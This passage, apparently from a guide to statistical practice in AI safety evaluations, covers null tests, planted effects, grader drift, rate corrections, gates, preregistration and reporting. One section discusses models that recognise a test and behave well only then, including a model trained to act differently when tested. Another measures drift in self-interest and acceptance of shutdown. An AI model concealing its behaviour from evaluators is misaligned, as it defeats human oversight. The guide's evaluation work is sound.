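When a control check fails, the evaluators should therefore look for the cause. After fixing it, they run new controls and report the failed attempt alongside the successful one. If they find no cause, they can run a larger set of controls, provided the plan gave its size and pass mark. They then count the original controls in the total.

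### Null tests and planted effects

A *null test* compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference beyond chance comes from the evaluation. In the worked study, evaluators could compare the first two runs of each scenario with the last two, without extra runs.

With rare events, though, this comparison will nearly always pass, because each half contains only 100 trials per month, enough to detect only a very large difference. Evaluators can make the null test more sensitive by also comparing something common, such as how many tool calls the agent makes.

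A null test must vary whatever the real comparison varies. Bounite and Iklassov found that their benchmark listed the agent's tools in an order that depended on the hash seed, an arbitrary number that Python picks each time a program starts. On a server set up to give identical answers to identical inputs, repeating a run with the same seed changed nothing. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of one agent's 400 results but moved its overall attack success rate by at most 5 percentage points. A null test with a fixed seed would have missed this effect, and one that compared only overall rates might have missed it too, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Another agent had the same 8.2% rate under two seeds, even though 7% of its results differed.

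A fault that affects both samples equally will also pass the check. Sorting the tools alphabetically, with capital letters first, happened to put the attacker's tool at the top of every list. For one agent, this raised the attack success rate by 18.8 points compared with the reverse order. Two samples that both used the sorted list would have agreed despite this effect.

Null tests can also check the error bars. Bounite and Iklassov compared runs of the same undefended agents under different seeds and found that the variance of the success rate was 1.7 times what the formula for independent cases predicts. At that ratio, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would have a real one of about 13%. The variance was too high because one seed set the tool order for every case. When they gave each case its own random order, the ratio fell to 0.9.

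*Planted effects* test for the opposite error, missing a real difference. The researchers split 12 runs of Llama-3.1-8B at random into two groups of six, then changed some successful attacks in one group to failures to simulate a defence of known strength. A test that used all the runs detected a 3-point effect in all 2,000 repetitions and a 2-point effect in 74.5% of them. McNemar's test on one run from each group detected the 3-point effect in 29.5% and the 2-point effect in 12.8%. These figures are only illustrative because they come from a single pool of 12 runs. The method needs no new trials, and it tests the analysis code that the study will use.

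### A calibrated test for drift

Kaplan combines several of these checks in an instrument for detecting *disposition drift*, a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down. The main test of self-interest used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to measure whether the model would turn down money, access or influence that its task didn't require.

For the null test, Kaplan sampled 40 model configurations twice each. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but differences in opposite directions partly cancelled, leaving an average of 0.6 points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance, so requiring all 40 to pass would have rejected a sound instrument. The unmodified model's results also varied by up to 3 points between servers, which a null test on one server cannot detect.

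Kaplan made positive controls with known doses of harmful data by training copies of two small models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Kaplan compared these with a copy trained only on correct answers, because any training can change a model. For instance, training Llama 3.1 8B on correct advice alone lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points.

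Kaplan also measured where the noise came from. When the grader scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The grader's inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a more consistent grader would. But these figures cover only random error, and a grader that makes the same mistake every time adds no noise and passes every null test.

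The smallest shift the instrument could detect with 80% power was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, its answers varied more and the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 8 points. For a separate set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Any report that finds no change should include these figures.

Whether the models reasoned before answering affected the results far more than any of this noise. When both reasoned first, the copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers scored 1.2 points worse on self-interest than the copy trained on correct answers, a difference well within what chance could produce. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30.4 points worse. On medical questions, the grader labelled 2% of the harmful-trained copy's answers harmful with reasoning and 42% without. Even about 256 tokens of reasoning hid roughly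 four-fifths of the change in self-interest.

The positive control had passed with reasoning on, because the copy trained entirely on harmful answers scored 12 points worse, but the test missed the copy trained on 75% harmful answers. Positive controls should therefore include weak cases, and a pass applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models with reasoning on and off. The results come from two small models that Kaplan altered deliberately, so they don't show how strongly reasoning masks the effects of harmful training in larger models.

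### Has the model changed, or the grader?

A language model used as a grader can also change without notice, so a fall in the tested model's scores may mean only that the grader has become stricter. Li distinguishes a change in the grader from a change in the tested model by using *anchors*, a fixed set of replies that people have already scored. The tested model can't affect these replies, so if the grader starts scoring them differently, the grader has changed.

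In Li's main experiment, a monitor watched a stream of 1,200 replies for a fall in quality. After every fifth reply, the current grader rescored one of 200 anchors, and an e-process tracked the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores. If the quality monitor raised an alarm first, the system waited up to 300 more replies for an alarm from the anchors. If one came, the system attributed the quality alarm to the grader.

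Li tried two real changes after the 300th reply. The first replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more generous Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs, with a median delay of about 500 replies, and in 50 of 60 runs on a second dataset of text summaries. The system never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy case, since a more generous grader can't lower scores.

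The second change was harder because it made the grader's instructions stricter, which could make a healthy product look worse. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse. The system identified the grader's change in 110 runs and wrongly attributed the result to the product alone in the other 10. On the summaries, it identified the grader's change in all 120.

When nothing changed, the anchors raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs. The standard test described earlier, a z-test repeated on a rolling window, raised one in 75% of runs, and in 67% on the second dataset. An older method with a carefully tuned threshold kept false alarms to 8%, but it detected the generous grader in only 8% of runs on the first dataset.

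With too few anchors, the system can mistake a change in the grader for a change in the product, which can be worse than simply losing power. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 replies, an artificial change in the grader triggered the quality monitor long before the anchors could reveal it. The system then attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed. With 200 anchors and a check every five replies, it never made this mistake.

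The worked study has monthly looks, so its evaluators can regrade the whole anchor set each time. Suppose the set has 100 transcripts with events and 300 without. If the grader is as consistent as Kaplan's, about 6 of the 400 labels will change by chance. If a run fails the check when more than 12 labels change, a sound run will fail about 1% of the time. But this check is too weak to rely on alone when events are rare. If the grader began to flag an extra 1% of harmless trials, an observed rate of 1% would double, but only about three more anchor labels would change, and the run would fail the check only about 12% of the time.

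It is safer to keep every transcript and grade all five months with one version of the grader at the final look. This makes the months comparable, but the labels may still be wrong. The anchors' human labels can also go out of date if the definition of an event changes, and an anchor set that covers many topics may miss a change in the grader that affects only one.

### Correcting a rate for grader errors

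A grader's *sensitivity*, $Se$, is the share of real events that it flags, and its *specificity*, $Sp$, is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is $\pi$, the expected share of flagged trials is

$$q=\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from medical screening:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Suppose the true rate is 1%, the grader detects 90% of events, and it wrongly flags 2% of harmless trials. In 1,000 trials, the grader finds 9 of the 10 events and also flags about 20 of the 990 harmless trials. The observed rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false. The correction recovers the true rate: $(0.0288-0.02)/0.88=0.01$.

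Model A ended the fifth month with 28 flagged attempts out of 988, or 2.8%. With this grader, a true rate of just under 1% would explain them. Model B had 10 flags in 1,000, which the correction turns into a rate of −1.1%. A rate can come out negative by chance or because the assumed error rates are wrong. If the grader flagged 2% of harmless trials and the trials were independent, Model B would have 10 flags or fewer only about 1% of the time, even if it never broke the rule. So Model B's result is evidence that the grader flags less than 2% of harmless trials, at least on Model B. The grader's error rate could be higher on Model A, since the rate of flagged controls varied considerably between models in *Mind the GAP*.

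The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates that go into it. If the evaluators had found 2 flags in 100 negative controls, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-flag rate would be 0.6% to 7.0%. Model A's corrected rate could then be between zero and about 2.5%, before accounting for its own sampling error.

When events are rare, people can check every flagged attempt. Reviewing Model A's 28 flags would remove the false ones, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes and don't know which model they are judging. Missed events are harder to find. If reviewers checked a random 300 of the 960 unflagged attempts and found no events, as many as seven could plausibly remain among the other 660.

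Comparisons are less sensitive to false flags. If the grader has the same error rates for both models, the expected difference between the observed rates is

$$q_A-q_B=(Se+Sp-1)(\pi_A-\pi_B).$$

False flags add about the same amount to both rates, so they don't create a difference where none exists. But they make the ratio between the rates too small, and missed events shrink the difference. By this formula, a grader's biases cancel only in part when it judges a model before and after a change, although Kaplan argues that they cancel. Kaplan's medical grader labelled 77% of known harmful answers as harmful and made no false flags on 200 correct ones. The most harmful copy of Qwen, with reasoning off, had an observed rate of 54%. If the same error rates applied to its answers, the true rate would be about 70%.

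### Gates weaker than their names

Zhou's protocol applies several gates before comparing two language models' *tail shape*, a measure of how quickly extremely toxic replies become rarer as toxicity increases. The models must have similar average toxicity, both overall and among their worst replies. Each must also have enough extreme replies, the statistical curve must fit those replies, and the result must not depend on exactly where "extreme" begins.

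In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to change its tail shape by 0.28, well above the 0.10 that Zhou considered meaningful. The data passed the test of fit but failed the sample-size gate, because each condition had only 100 extreme replies. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

Even this gate can pass an underpowered study. It requires 500 extreme replies, but Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 1,570. A study that barely passes would have roughly 35% power to detect that difference. Zhou also drops a hypothesis when a gate fails. In a safety evaluation, that would be a mistake if the hypothesis is that a model misbehaves, because a broken test is no evidence that the model behaves well.

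A gate can also check less than its description says. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) studies how the effect of altering a model's internal activity differs between chat and agent tasks. The planned gate required the alteration to change the model's behaviour by at least 25 percentage points and to have more effect than random alterations of the same size. A published erratum reports that the code checked only the first condition. Applying the second would have removed one of the eight cases, but not one that supported the main finding. According to another erratum, a measure called "length-controlled" was still correlated with the length of the replies. The errata did not change any fitted numbers.

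Pinto also describes an automatic check that was supposed to read a published figure caption but read a different file. Its test planted an error in that other file, so the check appeared to work. Evaluators can avoid this by planting a fault where a real one would occur. For example, they can make the server reject every request in a trial run and confirm that the final report shows "not measured" instead of "0%".

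High agreement between graders can also be misleading. If events occur in 1% of trials, a grader that never flags anything will agree with a perfect one 99% of the time. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found perfect agreement among three graders in one scenario and labelled it degenerate, meaning it was not evidence of independent agreement. Their eleven-gate protocol has four verdicts: pass, partial, fail and untested. The "untested" verdict stops readers from mistaking a gate that nobody ran for one the study passed.

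### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation can pass all five gates even if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. The positive controls show that the grader would detect the forbidden action, but the model doesn't take it. The null test compares two samples from the same test, so the model behaves equally well in both.

Kaplan looked for signs of this problem. Two grader models gave the questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. But the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. For most versions of Qwen, the written reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions mentioned being tested. The figure reached 75% when Kaplan put 100 harmful medical answers in the conversation beforehand, yet the model's answers did not become more harmful.

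This is some evidence that test recognition did not drive Kaplan's results, where the drift was a side effect of training. It doesn't cover a model that hides its behaviour on purpose. Researchers cited by Kaplan have trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so that possibility is not just theoretical. Kaplan also had no real user questions for comparison.

In another case that Kaplan cites, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Declining is the right response to a failed gate, but the evaluator can only do so if the model shows some sign of recognition. Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use and reading the model's internal activity. The experiments did not test whether either method would expose deliberate concealment.

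## Writing the plan and the report

Model A's result depends on choices that the evaluators could have made differently. The difference between Models A and B passes the O'Brien–Fleming threshold but not Pocock's, and would pass neither if the design effect were 2.5 instead of the assumed 1.9. Readers therefore need evidence, such as a dated plan, that the evaluators settled these choices before they saw any events.

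### The plan

The plan for the worked study fits on about a page:

| What to fix in advance | The worked study's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Model A take the forbidden action more or less often than Model B? |
| Models | Six pinned snapshots, with their settings, tools and exact instructions |
| Unit | One trial; the independent unit is the scenario (50 new ones a month, 4 runs each) |
| Denominator | All attempts except infrastructure failures and unreadable outputs; a refusal to begin counts as no event |
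| Broken scenarios and reruns | Remove a broken scenario from all six models; no reruns of single attempts |
| Grader | One named version with fixed instructions, which regrades every transcript at the final look |
| Interval for each rate | 95% Wilson with a design effect of 1.9; repeat the analysis with 1.3 and 2.5 |
| Main comparison | Model A's rate minus Model B's, two-sided, with a 5% study-wide false-positive rate |
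| Minimum detectable effect | A rise from 1% to about 3.6%, with 80% power |
| Looks | Five, one a month, with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds; error spending if the schedule changes |
| Other claims | Whether each model's rate is above 1%, tested once after the fifth look with Holm's method |
| Gates | Five checks, with a pass mark and an action on failure for each |
| Changes | A dated log |

The exclusion rule should also cover ways a run could end that haven't occurred yet, because evaluators who write a rule after a strange failure already know which model it affected.

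Each entry in the change log needs the date, the change, the reason, the results it affects and whether whoever decided on the change had seen any event counts. An entry might read, "12 February: replaced a faulty file server for all six models. Nobody involved had seen the February results."

Evaluators also need separate scenarios for developing prompts and testing the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from the US, the UK, the EU and seven other members, suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation as a starting point for existing benchmarks. The evaluators in the worked study need all 250 scenarios for their final results, so they would do better to write a few dozen more for tuning.

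### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means committing publicly to a plan before collecting data, usually by filing it with a registry that records the date. Psychologists adopted it widely after a crisis over findings that other researchers could not repeat. In a large replication project published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

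*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template in which researchers record the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings, the grader and how refusals are treated. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. The template allows staged designs, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%, as long as the rules are set in advance. A schedule of looks is also a rule of this kind and can be preregistered in the same way.

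To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's numerical estimates towards it, as it does with people. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and analysis rules gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The effect varied from the opposite direction to well above the usual human range. A researcher could have picked versions that supported almost any conclusion, but the spread doesn't measure how often researchers report false findings, because some of it must reflect real differences between models and questions.

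Vaccaro argues that preregistration is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because low costs make it easier to search for a striking result. Critics see little value in preregistering such experiments and say that anyone who doubts a result can rerun the published code. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published version doesn't reveal the abandoned ones. This reply is even stronger for agent evaluations, which can cost too much for outsiders to repeat.

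Preregistration can't stop someone from trying several versions first and registering the one that worked. The template asks researchers to confirm that data collection hasn't begun, but a registry can't verify this. Safety evaluators have reason not to publish their scenarios early, since developers could train models on them. They can instead register a hash of the scenario file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. In the worked study, they would register a hash for each month's batch before running it.

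### Registering before the model exists

Researchers can't search for a favourable result on a model that nobody has released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a procedure based on this. Researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run the final analysis on the first of those to be released.

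The paper tests the procedure on two tasks where any apparent effect is false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews written in 2020, before public chatbots, were AI-generated. In the other, they read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. They should choose the second day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations, some with leading instructions, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

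In the review task, 17 of the 23 manipulated results disappeared on the next model released (73.9%, 95% interval 53.5% to 87.5%). In the diary task, 32 of 44 did (72.7%, interval 58.2% to 83.7%). The researchers also registered their own study on 25 March 2026, and 6 of 7 manipulated results disappeared on the first eligible model, released six days later. When they simulated a researcher who chose the most promising configuration to register, the procedure still blocked at least 60%. The median wait for a new model was about 10 days.

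Many of the blocked results were probably due to chance. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 diary results reached 59%, the paper's cut-off for significance. In the paper's published results, 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration in the diary task passed the 53% mark. Among configurations that had passed it on one model, 27% passed again on the next. A configuration that had passed once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to pass again, and a test on fresh diaries might have blocked as many. In the review task, the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%, so some of the manipulation did carry over.

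Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each, and that a researcher could secretly register many configurations and report only the one that worked, although registries have some safeguards against this. For safety evaluators, the main limitation is that the result is about the next model, so a customer choosing between Models A and B today can't use it. The procedure suits a release study much better, because the evaluators can register their scenarios, grader and comparison before the developer releases the new version.

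### The completed report

Suppose the worked study ran from January to May 2026 and passed all its gates. Its main table would look like this:

| Model and snapshot | Dates | Attempted | Excluded | Scored | Events | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | Look | Correction | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2025-12-04 | Jan–May 2026 | 1,000 | 12 (infrastructure) | 988 | 28 | 2.8% | 1.7% to 4.7% | 5 of 5 | O'Brien–Fleming | All passed |
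| B, 2025-11-18 | Jan–May 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.3% | 5 of 5 | O'Brien–Fleming | All passed |
| C, 2025-12-10 | Jan–May 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% | 1.2% to 3.9% | 5 of 5 | O'Brien–Fleming | All passed |
| D, 2025-10-02 | Jan–May 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 21 | 2.1% | 1.2% to 3.8% | 5 of 5 | O'Brien–Fleming | All passed |
| E, 2025-12-01 | Jan–May 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% | 1.0% to 3.5% | 5 of 5 | O'Brien–Fleming | All passed |
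| F, 2025-11-25 | Jan–May 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.5% to 2.6% | 5 of 5 | O'Brien–Fleming | All passed |

Each row repeats the dates, look and correction because people often copy a single row into a slide or an article. The intervals assume a design effect of 1.9 and use the fifth look's multiplier of 2.04 instead of 1.96. "Scored" includes refusals to begin. If Model A refused 20 tasks every month, a note should give the total of 100 refusals and the rate among accepted tasks, which is 28/888, or 3.2%.

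Another note should explain the 12 exclusions. Suppose they can all be traced in the logs to one server outage. Even if none of the lost attempts would have contained an event, the test statistic for the main comparison would fall only from 2.17 to 2.14, still above the threshold. If all 12 would have contained one, Model A's rate would be 4.0%.

The main comparison needs its own line, because readers can't work it out from the separate intervals. Model A's rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than Model B's, with a 95% repeated interval of 0.1 to 3.6 points and an adjusted p-value of about 0.04. The same line should give the planned checks on the design effect. The test statistic is 2.62 if the design effect is 1.3, but 1.89 if it is 2.5, which would not count as a difference.

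The evaluators can then summarise each model in a sentence:

| Model | What the study supports | A common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Model A took the forbidden action in 2.8% of trials (95% interval 1.7% to 4.7%), more often than Model B, if the design effect is close to the assumed 1.9." | "Model A is three times as dangerous as Model B." |
| B | "Model B took the forbidden action in 1.0% of trials, and its rate in similar scenarios could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.3%." | "Model B is safe, with a violation rate of only 1%." |

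The overstatement about Model A presents the observed ratio of 2.8 as exact, although the interval for the difference starts just above zero. The study could declare a difference only if the observed gap was at least 1.7 points, so the observed gap of 1.8 may well exaggerate the true one. The study also measured only one forbidden action, whereas "dangerous" could refer to any kind of harm.

Whether Model B is safe depends on how people use it and how much harm each forbidden action does. If it carried out 10,000 similar tasks a month, the interval would correspond to about 40 to 230 forbidden actions a month.

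### What "±" means

A press release might shorten Model A's result to "2.8% ± 0.7". The 0.7 is the standard error in percentage points, but many readers would take it for the half-width of a 95% interval and conclude that the rate is between 2.1% and 3.5%. The 95% interval in the table is more than twice as wide.

There is no universal convention for what "±" means. NIST normally reports its own measurements with two standard uncertainties after the "±", which gives roughly 95% confidence, but makes an exception for measurements traditionally reported with one. In AI evaluation, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points to averages from the company Scale AI with an unlabelled "±". It also quotes a label from Anthropic that gives the source of the error bars as "bootstrap sampling within problems" but doesn't specify whether they are standard errors or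 intervals. Resampling only within problems would also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. METR, which evaluates AI agents, labels its error bars as 95% confidence intervals.

For a rare behaviour, it is better to give both ends of the interval than to use "±", since the upper end is usually further from the observed rate than the lower end. Charts should show the interval method and confidence level beside the bars.

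### When the study departs from the plan

Vaccaro considers departures from a registered plan acceptable if researchers disclose and justify them. Disclosure lets readers judge the departure, but it doesn't bring the false-positive rate back to 5%. The claims evaluators can still make depend on what went wrong.

Suppose the money runs out after the third look. The evaluators could write: "We planned five looks and stopped after three because our funding ended. The difference had not reached the planned threshold (1.88 against 2.63). Model A's rate was 1.9 points higher than Model B's, with a 95% repeated interval of −0.8 to 4.5 points." Each model's rate and interval remain usable, but the evaluators can't claim that the models differ or that they are equally safe. If they had known before the third look that it would be the last, error spending would have let them use the rest of their 5%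 at that look. The threshold would then have been about 1.96, still above the observed 1.88.

If a gate fails, the affected results should appear as "not measured" until the evaluators have taken the action in the plan. The report should give the gate's result, the cause of the failure and the repair. If the grader catches only 15 of 20 known events in April, the evaluators can recover the month's results by regrading the transcripts, which are still intact. A broken test harness may leave nothing to regrade. Even if there is no usable rate, any event that a person confirms in a transcript proves that the model can take the forbidden action.

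An unplanned look might be a manager opening the results page in mid-March and seeing the event counts for each model. The evaluators should report who looked, when, what they saw and what they did next. If nothing changed and the results didn't prompt the look, the evaluators can count it as a sixth look and recalculate the later thresholds using error spending. With an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function, one extra look changes those thresholds only a little.

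Changing the scenarios or the grading after seeing the results does more damage. The earlier trials then become a pilot, and only later ones can support the main claim. A change at the end of March would leave only the April and May results, with 13 events in 400 trials for Model A and 6 in 400 for Model B. The test statistic would be 1.18, far too low to declare a difference.

### What official guidance asks for

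NIST introduced NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing, running and reporting automated tests of language models, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The international network was still citing the draft in July. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual test items and qualify their claims. It also separates variation between runs from variation between test items. The comment goes through the draft stage by stage and doesn't mention repeated looks, but its subject is reliability, so this is only weak evidence that the draft leaves them out.

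The network's July 2026 document recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and doing a power analysis where possible. It calls preregistration best practice, and includes in it preparing and approving draft reports before the evaluators get access to the model. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which would help readers find unreported attempts. It gives no guidance on repeated looks. It doesn't fully cover a study like the worked example, because it excludes the interpretation of results and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

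The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less specific about statistics. As the network summarises it, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Uncorrected looks would weaken internal validity, which is whether a result is correct for the conditions tested. But the requirements don't specify how many looks to allow or how to correct for them.

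More guidance is coming for other kinds of study. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do tasks. Repeated looks cause the most trouble in monitoring, and NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring methods. Until AI guidance covers repeated looks, evaluators can follow the rules for interim looks in clinical trials.

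### Judging someone else's report

These questions are in order of importance, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. Did the test work? Look for positive and negative controls, and for evidence that every model could use the tools.
2. What did the evaluators count, and what did they divide by? A rate per trial, per scenario and per accepted task can all differ for the same model.
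3. What happened to the missing attempts? Compare the numbers launched and scored for each model, and check whether the losses could have hidden events.
4. How many independent scenarios are behind the rate? A thousand runs of ten scenarios say little about other situations.
5. What does the interval mean? It should have a method and a level, and it should allow for repeated runs of the same scenario.
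6. How many looks and comparisons could have led to a claim? If no dated plan answers this, treat a surprising result as a reason for a new study.
7. Did the evaluators test the difference itself, and how large a difference could they have missed?
8. Does the conclusion apply only to the versions, settings and kinds of scenario in the test?
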